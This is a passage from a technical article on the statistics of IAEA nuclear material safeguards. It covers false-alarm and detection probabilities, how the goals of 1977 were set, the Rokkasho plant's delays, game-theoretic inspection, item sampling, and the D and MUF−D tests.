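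The critics differ on what to do about the threshold. Lyman argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people accepted occasional false alarms at airports in exchange for security, and that the Agency should likewise tolerate more of them to raise its detection probability. At the example plant, raising the false-alarm probability α from 5% to 20% would raise the probability of detecting an 8 kg loss from 70% to 91%. At the large plant, it would mostly produce false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues add that each false alarm interrupts operations, and that in the past, operators who faced too many sometimes ignored them or switched off the detection systems. A lower threshold can therefore reduce actual detection even as the calculated probability rises.

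Both papers cite the unchanged 1% standard as evidence that measurements had barely improved between 1990 and 2001. But nobody has revised that standard, so it would have stayed at 1% even if measurements had improved. The critics' main argument does not depend on this point, because one annual balance at a large plant would probably miss the loss of 8 kg even at 0.3%.

### Accountancy as one layer among several

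The reply to the critics is that the Agency uses other safeguards alongside accountancy. Inspectors can put seals on tanks of plutonium solution to reveal unauthorised withdrawals, and point cameras at the spent fuel pool and the route by which fuel enters the plant. Process monitoring tracks the levels and flows in the tanks, and can reveal undeclared transfers. The Agency also evaluates everything it knows about the state, including any signs of a secret site where someone could turn diverted material into a weapon.

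This state-level evaluation has also reduced the work at declared plants. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the Agency may apply accountancy measures at a lower level in some of a state's facilities once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. By 2010 the Agency reported that 47 states had such "integrated safeguards".

Several layers of safeguards should detect more diversions than one layer would. If the layers work independently, the chance of missing a diversion is the product of the chances that each layer misses it. At the large plant, accountancy misses a loss of 8 kg about 94% of the time, so the other layers together would need a detection probability of almost 95% to bring overall detection to 95%. Detection at this plant therefore depends almost entirely on how well seals, cameras, process monitoring and State-level evaluation work.

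Inspectors can calculate their chance of detecting a diversion of stored items. Harms and colleagues considered a store of 1,500 fuel rods from which a diverter would have to replace about 100 with dummies to obtain 8 kg of plutonium. If inspectors scan 44 rods chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, assuming the scanner recognises every dummy it scans. Inspectors can do the same calculation for a random check of seals, provided that a broken or forged seal is always visible.

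Evaluators can do something similar for process monitoring if they specify the diversion in advance. They model the normal readings, add the effect of a diversion such as an undeclared transfer from one tank, and calculate how often the result would exceed an alarm limit. That frequency applies only to the specified diversion, and a diverter who knows about the monitoring would look for a different method.

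Detection probability is harder to estimate for cameras because it depends on how likely a diverter is to use a route that a camera covers, how often equipment fails and how often the person reviewing the images overlooks something. In 1981 Harms and colleagues wrote that methods for evaluating containment and surveillance were "not yet fully developed", and they did not try to combine these measures with accountancy in a single detection probability. Kuperman and colleagues gave no such figure 33 years later either. They call cameras and seals a useful complement to better accounting, but not a substitute for it.

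State-level evaluation is the hardest to quantify because inspectors have no list of secret workshops from which to draw a random sample, as they do for rods. Kuperman and colleagues doubt the approach's assumptions that the Agency can find every clandestine facility in a country and that nobody can send the diverted material to another country for processing. The evaluation also offers little protection against theft by employees, who might pass plutonium to a group with no connection to the state's nuclear programme.

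The strongest technical support for the layered approach comes from Harms and colleagues' proposal for very large fuel plants. They would enclose all the nuclear material, including scrap and waste, within one containment with as few openings as possible. Instruments would monitor the openings or inspectors would seal them, and an inspector would be present whenever someone broke a seal. The chance of detecting a removal would no longer depend on a small difference between measurements of thousands of kilograms. But the proposal was for fuel fabrication, which needs few connections to the outside. Kuperman and colleagues note that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

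All these measures also need access that a state or company may be reluctant to give. In 2004 inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant hidden behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said were there to protect proprietary technology. The two sides agreed on access later that year. A state that controls both the plant and the inspectors' movements might also interfere with several measures at once, and multiplying their miss probabilities would then understate the chance that all of them miss a diversion.

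The other layers probably raise the chance of detection well above 6%, especially for plutonium in sealed storage. But their defenders cannot show that the overall chance reaches 95%, because most of the difference would have to come from layers that have no agreed detection probability.

### Rokkasho in 2026

The plant in Miller's calculation, at Rokkasho in northern Japan, has still not opened. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began construction in 1993 and announced the 27th delay in August 2024. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) attributed that delay largely to the regulator's concerns about safety, including the model of the ground used in the earthquake-resistant design, and did not list accountancy among the reasons.

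The current deadline for completion is the end of March 2027. *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), a Jiji Press article, reports that in May 2026 the governor of the prefecture said another delay was certain, while the government's chief spokesman said the deadline had not changed. The company finished its explanations to the regulator in June, according to the Saitama Shimbun article *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). In September, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news, still described the country's reprocessing policy as lacking a clear path forward.

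Production would increase gradually after completion. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) summarises the company's provisional plan of January 2026, under which the plant would separate its first 600 kg of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. Output would reach 3,200 kg a year, from 400 tonnes of fuel, in the fiscal year beginning April 2030. At the same plutonium content, the full design capacity of 800 tonnes would yield 6,400 kg.

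The table applies the single-balance test to these amounts at an α of 5%. It shows the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg and, in brackets, the loss that the test would detect 95% of the time.

| Plutonium in the balance | If σMUF is 1% of throughput | If σMUF is 0.3% of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 600 kg (first production) | 38% (20 kg) | over 99% (6 kg) |
| 3,200 kg (planned for 2030) | 8% (105 kg) | 21% (32 kg) |
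| 6,400 kg (full capacity) | 6% (211 kg) | 11% (63 kg) |

The first row is probably optimistic, because errors in measuring the plant's inventory do not shrink in proportion to its throughput. The other two rows suggest that one annual balance would be a poor test for the loss of a single significant quantity, even with measurements much better than the standard. These two rows do not measure the performance of the whole safeguards system, which does not depend on one annual balance. The plant's σMUF is also a projection, and nobody can check it against a series of real balances until the plant runs at these rates.

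Lyman wrote in 2005 that none of the reports he had seen on Rokkasho's safeguards claimed that the plant could meet the Agency's detection goals, and that private communications strongly suggested the Agency was not convinced either. This evidence is more than twenty years old, and it consists of private communications that outsiders cannot check and the absence of a claim in the reports he had seen. Lyman also described the system as the product of a massive multinational effort and the state of the art in its time.

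Its designers named open and full cooperation between the Agency, the state and the operator as the most important factor in their success. Lyman points out that a state intending to divert plutonium would not cooperate like this. He was also concerned that the Agency shares an on-site analytical laboratory with the operator, partly to save money, which creates an opportunity for tampering. Sharing a laboratory could weaken the accountancy even without tampering. If both parties' results depend on the same instrument and calibration, they can contain the same systematic error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

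## Who chose the probabilities, and how a choice can be justified

At the example plant, an evaluator who sets α at 5% has a 70% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, and one who sets it at 1% has a 43% chance. The formula for the detection probability shows how much a lower α reduces the chance of detection, but someone still has to choose α. A committee of experts proposed the figures for IAEA safeguards in the 1970s.

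### The values of 1977

INFCIRC/153 calls for the timely detection of significant quantities, but its statement of the objective gives no figure for the amount, the time or the chance of detection. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, founded in 1975, had the job of supplying these figures. Carlson describes it in *SAGSI* as a group of safeguards experts from member states, appointed by the Agency's Director General. The group gives the Agency's staff outside advice and a way to sound out governments, so its recommendations were probably never purely technical.

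According to Cochran, the group worked on the problem for several years and decided that four quantities needed numerical values: the amount, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The objective in INFCIRC/153 does not mention false alarms, but any test for losses can produce them. In 1977 the group sent its figures to the Agency as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. It said explicitly that they were not requirements, and the Agency accepted them on those terms.

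The IAEA listed the goals in its 1983 booklet, which traces them to the safeguards report for 1977:

| Quantity | Goal |
|---|---|
| Amount | One significant quantity (8 kg for plutonium) |
| Detection time | About as long as it takes to turn the material into weapon components: 7–10 days for plutonium metal, 1–3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, about a year for natural or low enriched uranium |
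| Detection probability | 90–95% |
| False-alarm probability | Below 5% |

The amount and the time have a physical basis, because a weapon needs a certain mass of metal and making the parts takes a certain number of days. The booklet gives no such basis for the two probabilities. The Agency wrote that its detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and also depended on policy. The detection probability had to be high enough to deter a state and reassure the others, and the level of reassurance needed was "a matter of judgement". The simplest explanation is probably that 95% and 5% are both conventional levels in statistics.

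The Agency had clearer reasons for setting numerical criteria than for choosing particular values. Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, who were members of its staff, wrote in *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (1978) that numerical criteria would define adequate safeguards, provide a basis for designing and assessing them, and let operators and national authorities anticipate their impact. A false-alarm probability of 3% would have served these purposes as well as one of 5%, if everyone had known it beforehand.

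A study from the same period shows why the goals could not have been requirements. Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, modelled inspections at plants that make fuel from low enriched uranium. In one case, the plant processed 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its σMUF was 0.3% of throughput, equal to the international standard. The chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235, one significant quantity, was about 18%. A rule requiring a 90% chance of detection would have put that plant in breach even though its measurements met the international standard.

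### Several decisions, several false-alarm probabilities

The Agency added in a footnote to the booklet that it used the 5% only to calculate how many items to sample. It explained that the actual false-alarm probability was far lower because inspectors would follow up any anomaly and rule out innocent causes. So the 5% was the chance of starting an inquiry without cause, not the chance of wrongly accusing a state.

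Mullen and Reardon reported "some controversy" over the role of α and said it had several roles. At one extreme, an inspector checks one group of containers, and a false alarm means some extra evaluation. At the other, the Agency's Board of Governors reports a state to the United Nations Security Council, and a false alarm means an unjustified accusation of diverting material. Each of the many decisions in between could have its own α. Various working groups had recommended values from 1% to 10%, which Mullen and Reardon took to mean the chance per plant per year of starting an investigation.

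Suppose, for illustration, that the follow-up clears 99% of false alarms and confirms 90% of genuine ones. At the example plant, the chance of a false accusation is then 5% × 1%, or one in 2,000 balances. But the chance of catching a real loss of 8 kg also falls, from 70% to 63%. The footnote mentions the benefit of following up anomalies but not this drawback, which could be large if the follow-up is superficial or the state obstructs it.

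The same study tested how much the choice of α matters. The two analysts calculated 62 cases, varying α and six other inputs, and fitted an equation to the results. With the other inputs at the middle of their ranges, the equation implies that raising α from 1% to 10% increases the detection probability by about 21 percentage points. (One sentence in the study gives the opposite direction, but the fitted coefficients clearly show an increase.) Improving the inspectors' measurements from the worst quality considered to the best increases the detection probability by about 66 points. The analysts called the effect of α minor, which is fair only in comparison with larger effects such as that of measurement quality.

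They also found that α had almost no effect on inspection effort, whereas raising the target detection probability from 90% to 99% added about 55 inspector-days a year to an average of about 265. But they counted only routine inspections and left out the investigation of false alarms, which is the main burden of a high α.

### From 5% to 1%

In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA stated that α was usually 0.05 or less. In the 2022 edition, it described α as generally small and gave 1% as an example. In both editions, the IAEA explained that α is kept low to limit the number of false anomalies that staff must investigate.

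The 2022 definition gives no reason for the lower figure, which may not reflect a change in practice. The earlier wording, "0.05 or less", already allowed an α of 1%. Elsewhere in the new edition, the Agency describes thresholds of two or three standard deviations in either direction as typical. These give false-alarm probabilities of 4.6% and 0.27%, so 1% looks more like an example than a rule.

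If evaluators lowered the false-alarm probability from 5% to 1%, a loss would have to be 3.97 times σMUF, instead of 3.29 times, to be detected with 95% probability. At the example plant, that is 14.7 kg of plutonium instead of 12.2 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same probability, the plant would need a σMUF of 2.0 kg instead of 2.4 kg.

The detection levels have changed too. In 2001 the Agency used 90% for "high" and 20% for "low" when deciding how many items to sample. By 2022 it had added a medium level of 50%. These percentages are target probabilities of selecting at least one falsified item, so the chance of detection is lower if the instrument may fail to recognise that item as falsified.

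The 1983 goal of 90–95% therefore no longer describes all of the Agency's work. Its staff now write a separate safeguards approach for each state, which can specify the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. These approaches are internal documents, so outsiders cannot look up the value chosen for a particular state, although the glossary defines detection probability.

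### Probabilities written into law

The United States publishes its figures for domestic plants in Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of 2025, the rules required a company that held large amounts of weapon-usable material to test each stage of its process for sudden losses. The test needed at least a 95% chance of detecting the loss of five "formula kilograms", a unit that counts plutonium two and a half times as heavily as uranium-235. Five formula kilograms is 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity. For the most attractive forms of material, the company had three working days to detect the loss.

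This rule fixes the detection probability, so α depends on how precise the measurements are. If the standard deviation of the test is 0.5 kg, a company can detect a loss of 2 kg with 95% probability at an α of about 1%. If the standard deviation is 1 kg, the same detection probability requires an α of 36%. The company has a strong reason to improve its measurements, since its own staff have to deal with the false alarms.

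For the balance over a whole plant, which the company had to close at least every six months, the regulation instead set the threshold, which determines the false-alarm probability. The company had to investigate and report any discrepancy that exceeded both 200 grams of plutonium and three times its standard deviation. For losses, three standard deviations correspond to an α of 0.13%.

Such a threshold rises when a plant's measurements are imprecise, so the American rules also limited the standard deviation. The company had to investigate and report if the standard deviation reached 0.1% of the active inventory, which is roughly the sum of the opening stock, the closing stock and everything that entered or left. On the example plant's annual figures, the limit would be about 2 kg, so its σMUF of 3.7 kg would require an investigation whatever the MUF was.

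The American regulator can make such demands because it licenses the companies and can penalise them, whereas the IAEA has to negotiate with the states it inspects. A national system also guards against thieves and terrorists, for whom a small amount of material may be enough, while the IAEA looks for a government that wants at least one weapon.

### The best test for a given α

The usual procedure in statistics comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who in 1933 proposed fixing α first and then looking for the test with the highest detection probability. They proved that the best test compares how likely the data are under the two hypotheses. For one balance with normally distributed errors, the ratio is

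likelihood with a loss of L ÷ likelihood with no loss = exp[(L × MUF − L²/2) / σMUF²]

This ratio rises with MUF, so the best test is to raise an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on α and σMUF but not on L. The same test is therefore best for a loss of 2 kg or 20 kg, and an evaluator does not need to guess how much a diverter would take.

The theorem justifies the form of the test for a single balance, but it applies equally to an α of 0.1% and one of 20%. To choose between them, the evaluator needs a limit from outside the theorem. One possible limit is the number of anomalies to investigate, which is the reason the Agency gives. If the Agency tests 100 balances a year and has staff for two needless investigations, it can set α at 2%. The threshold at the example plant is then 7.6 kg, and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is 54%.

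Such a budget is easy to explain and treats every plant alike. But it makes the detection probability depend on the number of staff. If the Agency's funding were cut in half, α would fall to 1% and more diversions would go undetected, even though plutonium would be just as dangerous.

### Weighing the two errors

An evaluator could instead put a cost on each kind of error. Let p be the chance that a balance hides a loss of L, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing the loss. The expected cost per balance is

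(1 − p) × α × F + p × β × M

The evaluator should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)F / (pM). For a single balance, this gives a threshold of

L/2 + (σMUF²/L) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

The table applies the formula to the example plant, assuming that one balance in 1,000 hides a loss of 8 kg.

| Cost of a missed loss, in false alarms | Threshold | False-alarm probability | Detection probability |
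|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 kg | 1.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 kg | 14% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 kg | 50% | 98% |

The calculation can also be run backwards, to find how bad a miss must be relative to a false alarm for a given α to be the best choice. Under the same assumption, an α of 5% is best if missing 8 kg of plutonium is about 290 times as bad as a false alarm, and an α of 1% is best if it is about 70 times as bad. A ratio of 70 seems low, since 8 kg is enough plutonium to make a bomb. Someone who defends 1% on these grounds has to argue either that diversion is much rarer than one in 1,000 or that a false alarm does far more harm than wasting the inspectors' time. Both arguments are plausible. If diversion occurs in one balance in 100,000, an α of 1% implies that a miss is about 6,800 times as bad as a false alarm. And a false alarm can stop production and damage relations with a government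 whose cooperation the inspectors need.

This method makes explicit the assumptions that a fixed α hides, but agreeing on them would be difficult. The operator and its government bear much of the harm from a false alarm, while the harm from a missed diversion falls mainly on other countries, so the two sides would be unlikely to choose the same ratio. The formula also treats p as fixed, like the failure rate of a pump, but a government decides whether to divert and may take the inspectors' threshold into account.

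### Inspection as a game

In *Material Accountability* (1977), Avenhaus used game theory to analyse the control of nuclear material as a conflict, and he treated inspections that can produce false alarms separately from those that cannot. Avenhaus and Morton Canty developed the approach further in *Compliance Quantified* (1996). In such a game, the inspector chooses the false-alarm probability α, and the state chooses whether to divert material.

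In an example with invented payoffs, the state either complies or takes 8 kg from the example plant, and the inspector tests one balance.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, inspector 0 | State −1, inspector −1 |
| State diverts 8 kg | State +10, inspector −100 | State −10, inspector −20 |

A detected diversion is still bad for the inspector, who would have preferred that it never happened.

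Suppose that the inspector announces α in advance and keeps to it. A state that complies can expect a payoff of −α, because it suffers only from false alarms. A state that diverts can expect

10 × β − 10 × (1 − β) = 10 − 20 × (1 − β)

Complying is at least as good as diverting if

1 − β ≥ (10 + α)/20

The detection probability must therefore be slightly above 50%. At the example plant, this requires an α of about 1.6%, or a threshold of 8.0 kg. With a smaller α, the state diverts and the inspector's expected payoff drops to about −60 or worse. With a larger α, the state complies, but the extra false alarms lower both sides' payoffs. The best choice is therefore the smallest α that deters diversion, assuming the state complies when complying and diverting are equally good for it.

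This α depends on the state's payoffs, not on how bad the inspector considers a missed diversion. If the penalty for a detected diversion were 5 instead of 10, the inspector would need an α of 4.3%. If it were 20, 0.5% would be enough. A heavier penalty would therefore let the inspector raise fewer false alarms against honest states.

The inspector also benefits from announcing α in advance and committing to it. If the state is certain to comply, every alarm is false, and an inspector who is free to change the threshold will be tempted to raise it until alarms stop. A state that expects this will divert. Without a commitment, the game has an equilibrium in which the inspector still uses an α of 1.6% but the state diverts about once in 800 balances. The inspector's expected payoff is then about −0.09, compared with −0.016 with a commitment. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel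 Zamir analysed this advantage of "inspector leadership" in a 2002 survey of inspection games. The advantage is a better reason for fixing α in advance than administrative convenience, but it depends on the state believing that the inspector will act on an alarm.

With the same payoffs, an inspector at the large reprocessing plant, where σMUF is 80 kg, would need an α of about 48% to detect a loss of 8 kg slightly more than half the time. A single annual balance could therefore deter diversion there only if it raised a false alarm almost every other year.

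The IAEA cannot calculate a deterrent α in this way because it does not know the payoffs. It conceded in 1983 that it could not know how a state perceived the risk or be certain what penalties would follow detection, and that states were very reluctant to specify sanctions in advance. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to increase with the ability to detect.

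One part of the theory has nevertheless entered practice. Mullen and Reardon used computer programs that calculated the detection probability for a diverter who chose the best available strategy against the inspection plan. They reported that the Agency's staff in Vienna routinely ran the same programs. An analyst can make this calculation without knowing whether the state wants to divert anything.

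### What an alarm means when diversion is rare

If 100 out of 100,000 balances at plants like the example include a loss of 8 kg, evaluators using an α of 5% detect 70 of these losses and raise 4,995 false alarms at the other 99,900 balances. Only 1.4% of the 5,065 alarms are genuine. With an α of 1%, they detect 43 losses and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of the alarms are genuine.

The lower α makes each alarm about three times as credible, but the evaluators miss 57 losses instead of 30. Even then, 24 of every 25 alarms are false. The result depends heavily on how common diversion is:

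| Balances that hide an 8 kg loss | Genuine alarms at α = 5% | Genuine alarms at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.4% |

In the middle row, an alarm at an α of 5% raises the chance of a loss from one in 1,000 to about one in 72, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation. Anyone who thought an α of 5% meant that an alarm had a 95% chance of being genuine would overstate that chance almost seventyfold.

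A good follow-up check can greatly raise the share of alarms that are genuine. If it clears 99% of false alarms and confirms 90% of genuine ones, as assumed earlier, about 56% of the confirmed alarms at an α of 5% would be genuine. This holds only if the follow-up does not share the systematic errors of the first check.

An evaluator would need a figure for p to attach such a percentage to a real alarm, and the Agency publishes none. One obstacle to estimating p is the lack of data. According to the IAEA, by 1983 there had never been any overt sign that a state had diverted safeguarded material. That record is compatible with a diversion rate of zero, but also with a low rate that nobody detected. Past frequency would be a poor guide anyway, because a state's decision to divert may depend on the threshold the evaluator wants to set.

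The other obstacle is political. The Agency stressed in 1983 that it had neither the authority nor the means to evaluate states' future nuclear intentions. Its analysts now map the routes by which a state could acquire weapon material, but the IAEA specifies that they do not judge whether the state intends to use them. Publishing a p of one in 50 for one country and one in 10,000 for its neighbour would be such a judgement, and the first country could reasonably call it an accusation without evidence. Using the same p for every country would avoid singling any out, but few people would believe the figure.

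In practice, the Agency carries out lighter inspections in states in which it has found no sign of undeclared activities, much as an evaluator with a lower p would. But it presents that finding as a conclusion from the available information and attaches no probability to it.

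## How inspectors test the operator's own figures

If an operator falsifies the records to hide a loss, MUF can be zero, and then no choice of α will produce an alarm. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of the declared items and compare the results with the declarations. They seldom have time to measure everything, so they first work out how many items they need to measure.

### How many items to measure

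Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a diverter wants 8 kg. Emptying four cans is enough. If an inspector picks n cans at random, each empty can escapes selection with a probability of 1 − n/200, so all four escape with a probability of about (1 − n/200)⁴. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA glossary:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items and β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. D is the number of items a diverter must falsify to reach the goal amount, here 8/2 = 4. This D is unrelated to the D statistic. The inspector must measure 88 cans for a 90% chance of selecting at least one empty can, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance, all rounded up.

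The formula slightly understates the chance of detection, because an inspector does not pick the same can twice. The exact chance of detection with 88 cans is 90.4%. The gap is larger in a small store. *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) gives an example in which three of five items are falsified and the inspector measures two. The formula gives a 22% chance of missing all three falsified items, but the true chance is 10%.

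Most plants have several groups of items, and a diverter can take some material from each. A technical manual from the IAEA (1982) shows that if the sample in each group is large enough to detect the loss of all 8 kg from that group with 90% probability, the overall detection probability is also about 90%, however the diverter divides the 8 kg. For example, a diverter who takes 4 kg from each of two groups has a 32% chance of escaping detection in each, and so about a 10% chance (0.32 × 0.32) of escaping it in both.

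All this assumes that the operator cannot predict which cans the inspector will choose, or refill an empty can once the inspector has chosen. It also assumes that the inspector recognises a falsified can when measuring it, which depends on how much material is missing.

### Why one instrument is not enough

The Agency distinguishes three sizes of defect. An item has a gross defect if all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect if a fraction of it remains, and a bias defect if only a small part is missing.

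A detector that only registers whether a can emits the right radiation will reveal an empty can but not a half-empty one, so the inspector needs an instrument that measures the amount, such as a neutron counter. For a can of plutonium oxide, the target errors are 1% random and 0.5% systematic, which give the counter's result a standard deviation of about 1.1%. For a 2 kg can, three standard deviations is 67 grams.

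A diverter could stay below that by taking 40 grams from every can in the store, which also adds up to 8 kg. The inspector has to weigh a can and send a sample to a laboratory to detect such a small shortfall in it. If both parties' titrations meet the target values and sampling adds little error, three standard deviations of the difference between their results is about 18 grams.

| Taken from each can | Cans falsified | Cans to measure for 90% | Suitable method |
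|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | 88 | Simple radiation detector |
| 1 kg | 8 | 51 | Neutron counter |
| 200 g | 40 | 12 | Neutron counter |
| 40 g | 200 | 3 | Weighing and laboratory analysis |

(In the last row, one can would be enough, since every can is short.)

Removing less material from each container makes the loss harder to recognise, but the diverter then has to falsify more containers, so the inspector needs to measure fewer. The Agency can therefore reserve its slowest and most accurate methods for a small number of items. The 1982 manual gives the example of 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, with a goal amount of 1,500 kg and a target detection probability of 95%. The inspector checks 470 containers with a simple instrument. If that instrument reliably detects any shortfall above 20%, a diverter who wants to evade it must falsify at least five times as many containers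 as by emptying them completely. Measuring 96 containers with a better instrument is then enough to find a falsified one with 95% probability.

### Testing item by item

Burr (2016) describes the test that an evaluator applies to each measured item. The relative difference is

d = (operator's value − inspector's value) / operator's value

and the item raises an alarm if d exceeds 3δ, where δ is the standard deviation that the random and systematic errors of both parties would produce. For one correctly declared can, the false-alarm probability is 0.13%, or 0.27% if the evaluator also tests for cans that contain too much.

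An inspection involves many such tests. If each of k independent tests has a false-alarm probability of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^k

If 88 cans are tested in both directions at 3σ, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9973⁸⁸, or 21%. Testing only for shortfalls reduces it to 11%. Testing in both directions at 1.96σ, the usual 5% level for a single test, raises it to 99%, and the inspector should expect four or five alarms even if every declaration is true. To keep the overall probability at 5%, the evaluator has to raise each can's threshold to 3.44σ. The same arithmetic applies to one test repeated over time.

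The 88 tests are not independent, because the inspector measures all the cans with the same counter. If its calibration is off, every difference shifts in the same direction. With the errors assumed above, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one false alarm at 3σ from 21% to about 18%. If the systematic error were as large as the random error, the chance would be about 10%.

This improvement is smaller than it seems because the average number of false alarms per inspection stays at 0.24. Fewer inspections have false alarms, but those that do have more of them. In the case with equal errors, inspections with at least one false alarm have 2.3 on average. Several alarms in the same direction may therefore have a single innocent cause, such as a bad calibration. The same pattern also appears when a diverter takes a little material from every can.

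### The D statistic

The D statistic is designed to detect such a pattern. The evaluator averages the differences in the sample and multiplies by the number of items in the group:

D statistic = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

If the 88 measured cans are 40 grams short on average, the D statistic is 200 × 0.04 = 8 kg. When nothing is missing and the cans hold equal amounts, its standard deviation is

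σD = N × √(r²/n + s²)

where r and s are the random and systematic errors for one can, here 20 and 10 grams. With 11 cans σD is 2.34 kg, with 88 it is 2.05 kg, and with all 200 it is 2.02 kg. As Burr points out, further measurements cannot reduce the effect of the systematic error. The 1982 manual warns that the formula for sample size can even give a negative answer, which means that no number of measurements will achieve the desired detection probability.

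The table compares the two tests on the same 88 cans. Both use the neutron counter and test only for shortfalls, and each has an overall false-alarm probability of about 1%. The thresholds are therefore 82 grams for a single can and 4.8 kg for the D statistic.

| How the 8 kg is missing | Detection, item by item | Detection, D statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 empty cans | 90% | 73% |
| 200 g from each of 40 cans | over 99% | 91% |
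| 40 g from each of 200 cans | 69% | 94% |

The D statistic does worse with empty cans because the sample may contain only one of the four, which contributes just 4.5 kg. It does better when the loss is spread thinly, because averaging removes most of the random error. A diverter who knew that inspectors used only one of these tests would take material in the way that test detects worst, so inspectors have a good reason to use both. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the Agency sets the number of items to measure on the assumption that inspectors will use only item-by-item tests. The paper analyses plans that add the D statistic.

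### Combining D with MUF

For a whole material balance area, the evaluator adds up the D statistics of the groups, giving each the sign it has in the balance. The ending inventory has a minus sign. If the operator of the example plant declares 30 kg and the inspectors' measurements indicate 27 kg, the D statistic is −3 kg. MUF is zero, so

MUF − D = 0 − (−3) = 3 kg

This is the inspector's estimate of MUF. If the diverter instead lets 1 kg show up in MUF and hides 2 kg with false records, the result is 1 − (−2), which is again 3 kg. The expected value depends only on the total loss.

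The operator's measurement errors enter both MUF and D. If D covers every measurement in the balance, subtracting it from MUF removes the operator's systematic error, and the variance of MUF − D is σD² − σMUF². Avenhaus and colleagues considered this an important practical advantage, since an operator might exaggerate its systematic error and inspectors would find the claim hard to disprove. The exaggeration would not raise the alarm threshold for MUF − D.

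In the 1970s, Rudolf Avenhaus and others began examining whether this combination is also the best statistically. The 1980 study, from the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, applied the Neyman–Pearson method to MUF and D together. The best test weights the two statistics according to how much of the loss is left in MUF and how much false records are used to hide. The inspector does not know this division, so the study looked for the one that is hardest to detect. A diverter facing the best possible test should hide the whole loss in false records, and the best test against that strategy is MUF − D. Any loss left in MUF would help the inspector, because the errors in MUF and MUF − D are uncorrelated, so MUF would add independent evidence.

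The proof assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with known variances, and that the operator falsifies every item in a group by the same amount. The study called this kind of falsification "highly artificial". The study could not prove that MUF − D is best against a diverter who falsifies only some items, although its calculations for one plant gave broadly similar results.

That plant, near Hanau in West Germany, made fuel from highly enriched uranium. Over six months, σMUF was 2.9 kg and σD was 7.25 kg, so the standard deviation of MUF − D was about 6.7 kg. The table uses these values to compare a test of MUF − D with separate tests of MUF and D, at an overall α of 5% in both cases.

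| Loss | Detection with MUF − D | Detection with separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg, hidden by false records | 19% | 13% |
| 5 kg, all in MUF | 19% | 43% |
| 25 kg, hidden by false records | 98% | 94% |
| 25 kg, all in MUF | 98% | over 99% |

When the loss is in MUF, the separate tests do better because they use the operator's measurements, which in this case are true and more accurate than the inspector's. MUF − D does better when the records are false. A diverter can also exploit the separate tests by splitting the loss between false records and MUF. If false records hide about 22 kg and 3 kg is left in MUF, the separate tests' chance of detecting the 25 kg loss falls to 91%, while MUF − D's chance stays at 98%. MUF − D therefore offers the better guarantee against a diverter who knows which tests the inspector uses, but the difference is modest, and neither approach was likely to detect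 a 5 kg loss at this plant.

The study also found examples in which separate tests were better for some ways of dividing the loss, all at plants where the variance of D was more than twice that of MUF. When the ratio was below two, meaning that the inspector's measurements and sampling added less variance than the operator's errors, MUF − D was better in every example.

Testing D alone would be a mistake, even though a diverter's best strategy against the combined test is to falsify the records. If inspectors tested only D, the diverter would keep accurate records and let the whole loss appear in MUF, and the chance of an alarm would be no higher than α.

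### Dividing the false-alarm probability

An evaluator who tests MUF and D separately has to divide α between them. If the two tests are independent, with false-alarm probabilities α₁ and α₂, the rule is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) = 1 − α

If the two tests were independent, dividing an overall α of 5% equally would give each test 2.53%. But MUF and D are correlated, because both contain the operator's errors. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed α₁ + α₂, so giving each test 2.5% keeps the overall α at or below 5% whatever the correlation.

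*Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) used data from a reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, to test how much the correlation matters. It found that evaluators could ignore the correlation in practice, and that an equal division came close to maximising the probability of detecting a diverter who chose the best strategy. The 1980 study derived the optimal division exactly and showed that it does not depend on the amount the diverter wants. An evaluator can therefore set both thresholds before an inspection without deciding how large a loss to expect.

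Testing D and MUF separately also makes alarms easier to follow up. An alarm in D points to a disagreement over particular items, which someone can measure again, whereas an alarm in MUF suggests an unmeasured loss, a poor inventory or an open removal. MUF − D does not distinguish between these causes. The Agency's evaluations now include all three statistics, which gives evaluators more information but raises the overall false-alarm probability above that of any single test.

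### Measuring every flow

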